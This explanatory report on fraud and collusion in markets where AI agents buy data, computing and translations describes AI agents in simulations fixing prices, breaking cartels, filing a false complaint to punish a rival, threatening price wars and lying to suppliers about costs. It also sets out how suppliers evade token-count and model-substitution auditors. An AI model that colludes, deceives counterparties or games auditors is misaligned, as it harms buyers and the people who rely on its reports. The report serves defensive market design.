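If all three suppliers resell the same feed, the chance of an error is still 5%, and their agreement will make the error look more credible. If the three are Sybil identities with one owner, the consultancy pays three times for one opinion. It should therefore count owners and original sources, not payment addresses.

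Colluding suppliers have less control over evidence from outside the market. The consultancy's clients have invoices showing what they paid for shipping, and port authorities publish arrivals. The agent can also occasionally ask suppliers for a figure the consultancy already knows. The main drawback is delay, because an invoice may arrive weeks after the forecast that relied on the data. A supplier could also tell the truth about last month and lie about today, or keep its lies small enough to pass for the normal differences between honest suppliers.

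### Cheaper models and inflated token counts

The research agent can check some things about rented computing time by itself. It can time a job and reject a bill for 70 minutes if the job took an hour. It can run a short task with a known usual duration to see whether the processor is as fast as promised. If a calculation always gives the same answer, the agent can run it at two suppliers and compare the results, though this costs $4 an hour instead of $2.

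It is harder to check which language model produced an answer. Suppose the computing supplier also sells answers from a named model. The supplier can save money by sending some requests to a smaller or older model, and the consultancy sees only the text. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a mismatch between the supplier's answer and one from the named model is weak evidence that the supplier switched models.

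*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares several ways to detect whether a supplier has substituted a different model for the one it advertised, including asking the model what it is, running standard benchmarks and comparing the distribution of its answers with the real model's. It tests these methods against suppliers that try to avoid detection, for example by substituting the model on only some requests, chosen at random, or by using the real model whenever a request looks like a benchmark.

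The company TokenRhythm Technologies proposes a newer test in *API-TAIL* (2026). The auditor needs its own copy of the advertised model, which it uses to measure how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. For an answer made up of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, the score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ measures how unlikely token t is under the model, Hₜ is the expected value of sₜ at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. An honest supplier may use unusual settings, such as more random word choices, but these tend to shift all the scores together. A substitute model tends to give a few answers scores far above the rest. The test therefore adjusts for the shared shift and counts the answers that still score above 3.

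The study mixed real answers from substitute models into batches of answers from two openly available models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. In the main comparison, the substitute wrote 10% of the answers and each audit used 200 calls. The test caught the substitution in 33% of audits with short Qwen answers and 69% with longer ones. For Gemma, it caught 89% with short answers and nearly all with longer ones. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Among 26 services that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The researchers had judged these services honest from their documentation and a brief test, so catching a real cheat among them would have counted as a false alarm.

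The test did much worse than those averages when the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform. It caught none of the 10% substitutions in longer answers, even with 400 calls. At 25% substitution and 200 calls, it caught 7%. It also can't check a closed model, because the auditor has no copy to compare with. Still, two earlier tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same range of settings an honest provider might use, caught no 10% substitutions with 200 calls.

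A supplier can also use the right model but overcharge for it. Most model services bill by the token. Many models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and the buyer pays for those tokens without seeing them. *CoIn* (2025) distinguishes a supplier that reports a false count from one that pads the reasoning with low-effort filler, and proposes an independent auditor to detect both. For services that run whole agents, *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) adds the risk that the supplier inflates the number of hidden calls.

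*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security study of x402, reports that the auditor CoIn detected 94.7% of inflated token counts. But a supplier that knows how CoIn works can evade it. In *Token Inflation* (2026), researchers did this by reusing or inventing plausible passages of reasoning. This raised the count by an average of 1,469%, so a job that used 1,000 hidden tokens would be billed as 15,690. They also beat a statistical auditor that could see the full reasoning by over-reporting on some jobs and under-reporting on others, for a net gain of about 51%. Both auditors failed because they relied on evidence the supplier controlled.

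*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a test that uses only the responses instead of that evidence. A dishonest supplier can quietly push a model to write more than it needs to. The buyer adds a similar push and checks whether the response gets longer. If the supplier has already pushed the model, the buyer's push has little further effect. Of 15 commercial services tested, 7 showed this pattern. This doesn't prove that the seven were cheating, since some models may be wordy by default.

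The consultancy could avoid the counting problem by agreeing a fixed price per answer. The supplier would then gain nothing from extra tokens, but it would have more reason to use a cheaper model.

### What random checks can catch

It would be expensive to check every answer, but the consultancy can check a few at random. If a supplier downgrades a share q of its calls and every check is perfect, the chance that n checks catch at least one downgraded call is

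1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a supplier downgrades 20% of calls, ten checks will catch at least one downgraded call with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it downgrades only 1% of calls, ten checks have about a 10% chance of catching one, and it takes about 230 checks to reach 90%.

Real checks make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a check recognises a downgraded answer 70% of the time and wrongly flags a genuine one 5% of the time. When 20% of calls are downgraded, the chance that any one check raises an alarm is

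0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 18%.

Missing 30% of the downgraded answers would lower the 89% to 78% if false alarms weren't a problem. If they are, the result depends on how many alarms the consultancy requires before it acts.

| Quality of each check | Checks | Alarms needed | Cheating supplier flagged | Honest supplier flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 1 | 89% | 0% |
| Imperfect | 10 | 1 | 86% | 40% |
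| Imperfect | 10 | 2 | 56% | 9% |
| Imperfect | 30 | 4 | 81% | 6% |

If the consultancy acts on a single alarm, it flags most cheats but also 40% of honest suppliers. Requiring two alarms protects honest suppliers but lets nearly half the cheats through. Running 30 checks and requiring four alarms recovers most of the detection lost under the two-alarm rule, but costs three times as much.

The *API-TAIL* results show that a real test can perform far worse than the simple formula predicts. An audit of 200 perfect checks would miss a 10% substitution less than once in a billion times, but the actual test missed it about two times in three for short Qwen answers. Three audits would have a 70% chance of catching the substitution if the audits are independent and the supplier keeps substituting at the same rate. However, repeating the audit also raises the chance of wrongly flagging an honest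 supplier at least once, from 3.5% to as much as 10%.

The supplier must not be able to tell which calls the consultancy will check. Choosing from ordinary answers after they arrive is safest, because the supplier may treat a test question differently. For freight data, the agent could buy a second copy of one query in ten, which adds 10% to the bill. Checking a translation costs more. If a bilingual reviewer charges $30 a document, checking every one would raise the price from $15 to $45 a document, while checking one in ten would add an average of $3.

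A spot check usually comes too late to stop payment for a bad answer, but if the supplier has put up a deposit, the result may justify taking it.

### Escrow and the evaluator

Some translation errors are obvious, such as a missing paragraph or a wrong tariff code, but readers can disagree about others. Two competent translators will produce different versions of the same customs notice, so buying a second version for another $15 doesn't settle which is better, or whether either is good enough. If payment depends on quality, somebody has to judge it before the money is released to the translator.

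*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard for escrow between agents, sets out one way to check delivery. Each job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who decides whether the provider gets the money. In the earlier example, the consultancy is the client, acting through its research agent, and the translator is the provider.

The agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and the evaluator's address. Once either side has set the price at $15, the agent pays that amount into a smart contract. After that, it can't withdraw the money in its role as client. The translator submits a short reference to the finished document, typically a hash (a digital fingerprint). The contract never receives the translation itself. The evaluator then marks the job as completed, which pays the translator the $15 minus any platform fee, or rejects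 it, which refunds the consultancy. If the deadline passes with no decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

The deadline protects the consultancy if the translator or evaluator disappears. But if the translator delivers good work and the evaluator never responds, the consultancy can keep the translation and get its $15 back.

The standard lets the client be its own evaluator. This saves a fee and a delay, but a dishonest client could read the translation, reject it and collect the refund. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one participant asked why a client couldn't release the money itself, since this would be faster and more private when nobody disputes the work. Under the current draft, a client can do this only if it named itself as the evaluator at the start.

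Escrow is too expensive for small purchases. It takes five transactions: creating the job, setting its price, funding it, submitting the work and completing the job. Even if each cost only a quarter of a cent in network fees, as a simple x402 transfer does, the total would exceed the price of a freight record. Escrow also ties up the money until the evaluator decides. The fees and the delay are easier to justify for a $15 translation.

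An evaluator can be a person, an agent or a program. A smart contract can release the money after verifying a cryptographic proof, which suits a calculation with a precise specification. For other work, the documentation for Unibase's *ERC-8183 Settlement* describes a language model that scores qualities such as relevance and accuracy from 0 to 10 and approves the payment if the result passes a threshold. These numerical scores still depend on the model's judgment of what counts as accurate, and someone has to choose the threshold.

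The evaluator's decision is final under the standard, even if the evaluator is careless or bribed, and the consultancy has nobody to check the evaluator's work. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread pointed out that the provider and the evaluator could be the same person using two addresses. The translator could then submit a worthless file and approve it from the other address. The contract would release the $15, and the record would look like that of a normal completed job.

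## Suppliers that collude with each other

The consultancy can overpay if its suppliers fix prices instead of competing, even when every translation is good and every evaluator is honest. Suppliers can also collude by faking reviews for each other or bribing an evaluator, but fixing prices doesn't require any deception about the work.

Collusion is explicit when suppliers or their agents communicate and agree, for example by emailing each other a minimum price. It is tacit when, without any agreement, each supplier keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) warns that competition law may not cover tacit collusion between agents, because the law targets agreements between people. Agents might also hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, which would make an explicit agreement hard to find.

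### When a price agreement holds

Suppose the consultancy approves two suppliers of the same freight records. Each record costs them half a cent to provide. The research agent buys 500 records a day from whichever supplier is cheaper and will pay up to two cents a record. If the suppliers compete, the price falls towards half a cent. If they both charge two cents and split the orders, they make a combined profit of $7.50 a day, or $3.75 each.

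Either supplier could cut its price slightly and take almost the whole $7.50 for a day. But the other would then cut its price to cost, and neither would make any profit after that. The agreement holds if the future profit is worth more than the one-day gain.

Let n be the number of equal suppliers, Π their joint daily profit at the agreed price, and δ (delta) the discount factor, which is how much a supplier values a dollar tomorrow compared with a dollar today. The discount factor is lower if the supplier is impatient or thinks the trade may soon end. A supplier that keeps to the agreement earns Π/n today, and the same amount on every later day is worth less by a further factor of δ each time. The total value is Π/[n(1 − δ)]. A supplier that undercuts earns Π once. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

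Π/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two suppliers therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and five need at least 0.8. The minimum rises with the number of suppliers because each gets a smaller share of the joint profit but could still take all of it for a day by undercutting the others.

This condition is easy to meet when prices change daily. If there is a 1% chance each day that the trade will end, δ is about 0.99, which is enough for a hundred suppliers. Getting a hundred suppliers to agree on a price is much harder. The condition shows only that none of them would gain by leaving an agreement already in place. Competition is also stable, since a supplier gains nothing by raising its price while the others sell at cost.

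Secrecy makes undercutting more attractive. If the others take k days to notice, the undercutter earns Π on each of those days, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The table applies this with δ = 0.99 and adds the risk of a takeover, using the earlier figure of 2% a year for each supplier.

| Approved suppliers of the same product | Minimum discount factor | Longest delay in noticing a price cut that the agreement survives | Chance of at least one takeover in a year |
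|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 68 days | 4% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 40 days | 6% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 22 days | 10% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 days | 18% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5 days | 33% |

A short approved-recipient list protects the consultancy from strangers, but it also makes collusion easier. A few suppliers can reach an agreement and watch each other more easily than twenty can. The list also keeps out the competitor that would normally break up a cartel. If a newcomer offers the same records for 0.8 cents, the wallet will block the payment.

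In this example, the consultancy pays $300 a month for records that competing suppliers would sell for about $75. A thief who seized one supplier could steal at most $300 a month and would probably be caught eventually. The two colluding suppliers could overcharge the consultancy by $225 every month for years while delivering accurate records on time.

### Rigged bids

The consultancy could ask for bids instead of accepting posted prices, but suppliers can rig those too. In *Bidding Rings* (1992), the economists Preston McAfee and John McMillan compared groups of bidders that can pay each other with groups that can't. They analysed buyers at an auction, but the same reasoning applies to suppliers competing for a job.

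Suppose translating a customs notice would cost three translators $8, $10 and $12, and the consultancy will pay up to $15. In an open auction among honest bidders, the price falls until the second-cheapest translator drops out at $10, and the cheapest gets the job at that price.

If the translators can pay each other, they can first hold a private auction for the right to be the only serious bidder. The $8 translator wins because the job is worth the most to it. It then charges the consultancy $15 and gives the other two part of the extra $5.

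Without such payments, the ring can't easily find out which member has the lowest cost, because every member has a reason to claim that it does. McAfee and McMillan showed that, under common assumptions about costs, the ring can do no better than have all its members submit the same bid, so that the winner is picked at random. Here they would all bid $15. The consultancy pays the same as it would to the stronger ring, but the average cost of doing the job rises from $8 to $10, so the ring's average profit falls from $7 to $5.

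Agents can pay each other in seconds, which makes the stronger type of ring easier to run, but the payments may also expose it. If the winner of each job pays the losers over a public blockchain, anyone who knows their addresses can see the pattern. The ring could use other wallets, though, or disguise the payments as purchases, since suppliers often buy from one another.

### Learning algorithms, petrol stations and GPT-4

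Economists studied collusion between pricing programs before language models could run a business. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market where two sellers repeatedly set prices using Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. The programs could see recent prices but couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them to collude.

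The programs typically ended up with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back to about their earlier levels. The repeated-game condition relies on this sort of retaliation.

Adding sellers weakened the collusion but did not restore competition. In one setting, the profit measure fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn these strategies, which would take months even if they changed prices every minute.

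In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent adjustments. Margins didn't rise at stations with no nearby rival. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software, by 28% according to the 2020 working paper. The rise began about a year after adoption, which fits the idea that the software gradually learned to avoid price cuts. But the researchers couldn't observe the software itself, so the study doesn't establish how the prices rose.

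Language models can reach high prices much faster because they start with some knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds. One version of the instructions told the agents not to undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, and higher under the first.

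*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the experiment and reports that agents with the first prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars, while those with the second wrote more about undercutting and exploring. A supplier's owner could therefore raise prices by choosing one innocent-looking instruction over another. The paper suggests that regulators may need to examine prompts as well as code and prices.

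### Cartels of vending machines

The agents in those experiments could only set prices, so any collusion had to be tacit. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, gives agents more freedom in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Each agent manages a vending machine at the same location as its rivals' machines. It finds suppliers, sets prices, can email competitors, and tries to finish a simulated year with as much money as possible.

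In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing scheme, according to Claude World. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, though less than earlier models. In June, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

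The July games show how easily agents agree on a price and how quickly they break the agreement. Inc. Russia describes one cartel in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15. Once its rivals had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14. Sol then asked the simulation's management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

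That betrayal barely helped customers, because the price fell by only one cent and was still 43% above the wholesale cost. Opus matched the cut within a day, so Sol's advantage was brief, as the theory predicts when rivals can see each other's prices.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its July games. It also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar schemes, including dividing up products between competitors.

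By contrast, the newest models in the arena, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude in any of their four games together. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so a model could evidently do well without colluding.

It is hard to say how much of the change came from Opus itself, because a cartel needs willing partners and Opus 5 had faced different ones. The thirty rejections are better evidence than the absence of cartels, because they show that Opus 5.5 had opportunities or ideas for collusion and turned them down. Although the models refused to collude, all three lied to their suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price.

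Four or six games are too few to estimate how often a model will collude, and the participants knew that the market was simulated. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers acknowledged this and described the July results more as observations than as a firm comparison of the models. Co-founder Lukas Petersson still thought the results mattered, because people can usually tell a game from real life and nobody has shown that current models can.

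Some models may know details of the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the research paper behind the single-player version of the simulation, including how it calculated demand, and suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt. A model might collude more freely if it thinks no real customer will suffer, or less freely if it thinks researchers are watching. We can't tell from the simulations which effect is larger.

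### Why parallel prices prove little

If three freight data suppliers all raise their prices from 1 cent to 1.2 cents in the same week, they may have fixed the price, or they may all buy from the same port authority, which has just raised its fees.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* argues that collusion depends on how suppliers would react to a price cut, which prices alone can't reveal. If two agents charge a high price and one undercuts the other, a cartel requires the other to punish it with cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. The paper points out that researchers studying language models had inferred this punishment partly from correlations between one firm's price and its rival's last price, but prices also move together when each firm maximises its current profit. Researchers had also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives the agents' decisions.

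Prices can be high even without collusion, because a learning program that has tried too few low prices may never discover that undercutting competitors is profitable. This costs the buyer just as much as collusion does, but it is easier to fix, because one aggressive competitor can win all the orders without facing retaliation. The other program's response to the forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' experiment is therefore stronger evidence of collusion than high prices alone.

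The design of a test can also encourage collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) uses inexpensive models available in September 2026 to set prices for four competing firms. The prompt tells each model to maximise profit "over the long run" and says that the game will last an unknown number of rounds. The long-run goal encourages collusion because a patient seller has more to lose from a price war. The unknown length does too, because sellers who knew which round was last could undercut each other in it without fear of retaliation. That would remove the reason to keep prices high in the round before, and so on back to the start.

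*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level. In a check with a recent closed model, patient pairs raised prices by 57%, more than pairs running on DeepSeek-R1 had. Differences between the agents generally weakened collusion, but combining a large model with a small one could strengthen it, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. The agents also responded to a plain instruction to avoid collusion, unlike the Q-learning programs, which can't take instructions.

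These experiments show that agents can reach high prices without being told to collude, and they can isolate the effect of changing one condition. They are much weaker evidence of how often this will happen in a real market, where costs differ, customers leave, new sellers arrive and some owners forbid price-fixing. The German study supports the general concern but covers an older kind of software. Nobody has yet measured collusion among the suppliers that sell to AI agents, and most of the trade that researchers can see is too small and noisy to measure it.

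### More suppliers and less visible prices

Suppliers profit from collusion, so the consultancy can't rely on them to prevent it. The buyer or whoever runs the market has to impose any controls.

Approving five suppliers instead of two makes an agreement between them harder to reach and to police, but it also increases the risk that one will be taken over and means vetting three more companies. A cheaper alternative is to keep the payment list short and occasionally ask unlisted suppliers for quotes. If an unlisted supplier quotes 0.8 cents for something the approved suppliers all sell for two cents, an employee can investigate before anyone pays that supplier.

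The consultancy should also check that its suppliers are independent. If five addresses have the same owner, there is no competition between them. Suppliers with different owners may also compete less than the consultancy expects if they use the same model and instructions, though the results with large and small models suggest that mixing models won't reliably solve the problem.

Regularly replacing suppliers reduces what each one expects to gain from a long agreement. If a supplier has a chance s of staying on the list each month, the condition for collusion becomes

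δs ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With a monthly discount factor of 0.95 and a 20% chance of replacement, δs is 0.76, which is too low to sustain an agreement among five suppliers but high enough for three. At that rate, the consultancy would have to vet about one new company a month if it had five suppliers, which is a lot of work for a budget of $300. Replacing suppliers also differs from giving the same ones turns. If the consultancy sends orders to A, then B, then C regardless of price, it divides up the market for the cartel.

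Sealed bids can help by hiding price cuts from competitors, but they work badly if the buyer later publishes them. George Stigler observed in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that publishing every bidder's offer gives a cartel an excellent way to catch members that cheat. An x402 payment causes a similar problem, because the blockchain shows the winner's address and the amount within seconds.

The consultancy could combine a month's purchases from each supplier into one payment, so outsiders can't easily work out each item's price. If this hid a price cut for 30 days, the agreement in the earlier table would fail with five suppliers but survive with three. But the suppliers would have to trust the consultancy to pay at the end of the month, and they could still learn about price cuts from lost orders.

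### Setting a maximum price

A reserve price, the most a buyer will pay in an auction, limits the damage from collusion. But if a ring knows the reserve price, its members can all bid exactly that amount. The consultancy should therefore keep the reserve price out of its requests and any text the research agent might reveal to suppliers.

A tougher limit saves money but risks leaving the job undone. Suppose a translation is worth $15 to the consultancy, and each of three translators has a cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $5 and $15. If the translators compete, the best maximum price for the consultancy is $10. If they act as one ring that always gives the work to its cheapest member, the consultancy's expected gain from a maximum price r is

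(15 − r) × {1 − [(15 − r)/10]³}.

The second factor is the chance that at least one translator can do the job for r or less. The expected gain is highest when r is about $8.70. One time in four, no translator takes the job at that price. A consultancy that suspects collusion therefore does better with a lower limit, but only if it can do without some translations. If it has to file the customs notice today, its threat to walk away isn't credible.

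### Controlling messages between suppliers

The models in the vending simulation fixed prices by email. A marketplace could require suppliers' agents to use structured messages, with fields for price, quantity and delivery date but no free text. It could also stop suppliers from contacting each other about a job before bidding closes. These rules would block proposals like Sol's $2.15 minimum, at least within the marketplace.

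Structured messages would do nothing to prevent tacit collusion. The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested could not send each other messages, yet they learned to keep prices high. Suppliers can also talk outside the marketplace or use the price field to signal each other. For example, a supplier that briefly raises its price and then lowers it may be inviting its competitors to follow. Structured messages still have some value because they force a would-be cartel to use a slower or riskier channel.

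### Monitoring the whole market

A single buyer sees only the prices it is quoted, but a marketplace can compare bids from hundreds of jobs. It can look for suppliers that take turns winning, lose by suspiciously similar amounts or pay one another after each award. It can also look for prices that barely change when costs do.

*A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2006) examined prices before and after the collapse of a bid-rigging conspiracy in seafood sales to the US military. The average price fell by 16% when the conspiracy ended, while the standard deviation of prices rose by more than 200%. The paper then looked for areas of unusually stable prices among petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, and found none. Investigators can use such a screen to decide where to look, but prices may also be stable because costs are. A supplier that knows about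 the screen can add random variation to its prices.

Public payment records allow some monitoring without a marketplace, once the monitor has removed self-payments and circular transfers. But a price rise from one cent to two might reflect a cartel, or a purchase that included twice as much data. Buyers could get better evidence by pooling their invoices. They would need to keep the pooled invoices from suppliers, who could use them to identify cartel members that had undercut the agreed price.

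When monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, an operator could pay one supplier to lower its price for a week and see whether the others cut theirs by more than their short-term interests would justify. The test works only if the paid supplier keeps it secret.

### Rewarding the first to report

A leniency rule gives a conspirator a reason to expose the others. In the United States, the Justice Department offers immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company that reports a cartel and meets certain conditions. If two suppliers both fear investigation, each will want to report first. A marketplace could adopt a similar rule and suspend all the colluding suppliers except the first to provide convincing evidence.

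Leniency works best against explicit agreements between separate owners, since tacit collusion may leave nothing to report. It also does not help if the owners never learn what their agents have agreed to. An owner could require its agent to keep its messages and report any proposal to fix prices, but a colluding owner has no reason to do this, so the marketplace would have to make it a condition of entry.

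The operator must also check each report. In the vending simulation, Sol used the complaints system to try to get a rival punished for cutting its price. An automatic penalty could have helped enforce the price agreement. A supplier could also use false reports to remove an honest competitor.

A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may not want to act against collusion, because higher prices can increase its income. Charging a flat fee per job would weaken that incentive, as would letting buyers appoint the monitor. Reid and colleagues distinguish shared environments with agreed rules from open ones with no central authority. In an open market, no operator can exclude a cartel, so buyers have to share evidence with each other or take it to a competition authority.

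## Suppliers that collude with the buyer's agent or the inspector

A supplier can also collude with someone who is supposed to protect the consultancy. The translator might pay the evaluator to pass a bad document, or the computing supplier might pay the company that runs the research agent to send it more orders. Competition between suppliers doesn't prevent this, because whoever judges the offers or the work favors one supplier.

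### Why an inspector hides a fault

Jean Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied organisations with three levels. A principal can't watch a worker directly, so it hires a supervisor. For example, a government relies on its defence department to oversee a contractor, and a restaurant owner on the maître d' to oversee the waiters. In the consultancy's case, the translator is the worker and the evaluator is the supervisor.

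In Tirole's main illustration, a factory worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If nobody can secretly pay the engineer, a fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to lie, so the owner can safely cut the worker's pay for each reported fault.

Once secret payments are possible, the worker will pay the engineer to leave faults out of the report. Changing the engineer's wage doesn't help, because whatever the owner pays for each report, the two will choose the one that brings them the most money in total and split the money. In this example, the owner does better not to hire an engineer. Hiring one becomes worthwhile again if the owner later learns something about quality, such as the number of customer complaints, and can tie the engineer's pay to that.

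Tirole's 1986 version of the model is less bleak because the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. *Collusion et information asymétrique* (Laffont, 1997) explains that the supervisor finds proof of what the worker is hiding only some of the time. A bribed supervisor can therefore claim to have found nothing, which would be an obvious lie if inspections always succeeded.

The principal therefore has to make an honest report worth more than the bribe. Let S be the most that the worker would pay to keep the evidence hidden. Let k be the number of dollars the worker has to spend to give the supervisor a benefit worth $1, which is more than 1 if secret payments are risky or awkward to make. The bonus B for handing over the evidence has to satisfy

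B ≥ S/k.

Suppose the translator submits a document that cost almost nothing to produce and leaves out a paragraph. If the evaluator notices the missing paragraph but doesn't report it, the translator collects $15 from escrow, so S is $15. If k is 1.25, the largest possible bribe is worth $12 to the evaluator, so the consultancy has to offer at least $12 for proof of the fault. It can afford this because it gets its $15 back when it rejects the document.

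Laffont points out that the principal can also reduce the stake or make bribery more expensive. If the consultancy paid $9 on delivery and held only $6 in escrow, a bonus of $4.80 would be enough, but a dishonest translator would keep the $9. Bribery is harder when evaluators change often, because two parties that deal only once can't repay each other with later favours. Tirole suggests that this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

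The bonus formula makes the strong assumptions that the worker knows when the supervisor has found something and that their secret deal holds even though no court would enforce it. It also assumes that the supervisor has little to lose, so the principal has to rely on rewards. If the evaluator has a deposit to forfeit, the threat of losing it could replace part of the bonus.

Most importantly, the evidence has to be verifiable. A missing paragraph or a wrong tariff code qualifies, since anyone can confirm it. If the consultancy paid $12 for an opinion that a translation reads badly, it would be paying evaluators to invent complaints. An evaluator could also demand money from an honest translator in return for not complaining. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows the benefit of verifiable reports in a model where a supervisor monitors a worker's effort. Collusion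 there costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is verifiable.

An evaluator might also take a bribe not to read the documents. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying an inspector to misreport. An evaluator that passes every document unread saves the effort of reading, so it might accept a small bribe. The consultancy could occasionally submit a document with a known fault to check whether the evaluator is reading.

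### Conspirators who don't know each other's secrets

In Tirole's model, the two conspirators know the same facts, but colluding suppliers often don't. Each supplier has a reason to lie about its costs, as in the translators' bidding ring. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, asked how a buyer could use this lack of shared information to design "collusion-proof" contracts, which leave suppliers nothing to gain from a secret deal.

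Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, showed that a buyer loses nothing by considering only contracts that meet a slightly weaker version of this standard. For any result the buyer could get while its suppliers collude, there is a contract that achieves the same result and gives them no reason to collude.

In these models, the buyer can prevent collusion without losing anything if the suppliers' private costs are unrelated. If the costs tend to move together, preventing collusion leaves the buyer with a less efficient result than it could get from honest suppliers. Related costs help a buyer dealing with honest suppliers, because it can ask both for their costs and penalise a report that doesn't fit the other. Colluding suppliers can get around this check by making their reports match.

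These results assume two suppliers, each with two possible cost levels. They also assume that a neutral outsider arranges the secret deal and that enforcing it costs nothing. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) showed that the buyer can prevent collusion at no cost in many more settings, including some with three or more suppliers whose costs are related.

An auction illustrates their method. Suppose two translators each have a private cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between $5 and $15, and an urgent notice is worth more than $25 to the consultancy. In an ordinary auction, the lower bidder wins and is paid the higher bid, which averages $11.67. If the translators collude, the consultancy pays $15.

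In Che and Kim's auction, the consultancy always pays the losing bidder $11.67, and the loser then pays the winner whatever the winner bid. The translators can't change the consultancy's bill by colluding, and the cheaper translator already does the work, so rigging the bids can't create any extra profit for them to share.

The scheme has two practical weaknesses. The winning bid can be as high as $13.33, so the loser sometimes has to contribute as much as $1.67 of its own money. The translators could also agree not to take part, though the model rules this out by assuming they join before they can collude.

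The same idea can work for whoever runs the buying agent. If the consultancy rents its research agent from an outside operator, it could pay the operator a fixed $300 a month to cover all data, computing and translations, and let the operator keep what is left. The operator would then lose its own money if it overpaid a supplier. Tirole noted a similar exception, in which a supervisor who bears all the gains and losses has no reason to collude at the principal's expense. But the operator would also save money by buying worse data, so the consultancy would need a good way to check what it received.

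### A buying agent that favours a supplier

A language model has no use for a kickback, so the money goes to a person or company with influence over the agent, such as the operator that rents it out or an employee who writes its instructions. Suppose the consultancy approves a second computing supplier, which charges $2.40 an hour for the same machine that the first supplier rents out for $2. The research agent needs 100 hours a month and buys them all from the more expensive supplier. The consultancy pays an extra $40 a month, and the supplier passes half of that to the agent's operator.

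A takeover can have the same effect. An outsider who takes over the research agent can't send money to their own address, because the approved-recipient list blocks it. But if they have a partner on the list, they can make the agent order forty hours of computing that nobody needs, and the partner can share the payment with them.

If the operator also owns the more expensive supplier, it doesn't need a kickback. The whole $40 stays within one business, and there may be no suspicious payment to find. Unlike the outsider, the operator still has a contract and a reputation to lose.

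Checking each agent separately misses all three cases. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment protocol that applies eight checks before an agent can sign. They cover the amount, time, payee, blockchain and type of action, whether this is the agent's first payment, the balance it would leave, and the remaining budget. An order for computing at $2.40 an hour can pass all eight. The protocol also has the buying and selling agents both sign the agreed terms. This prevents either from changing the terms later, but it doesn't detect collusion, because colluding agents' signatures are also genuine.

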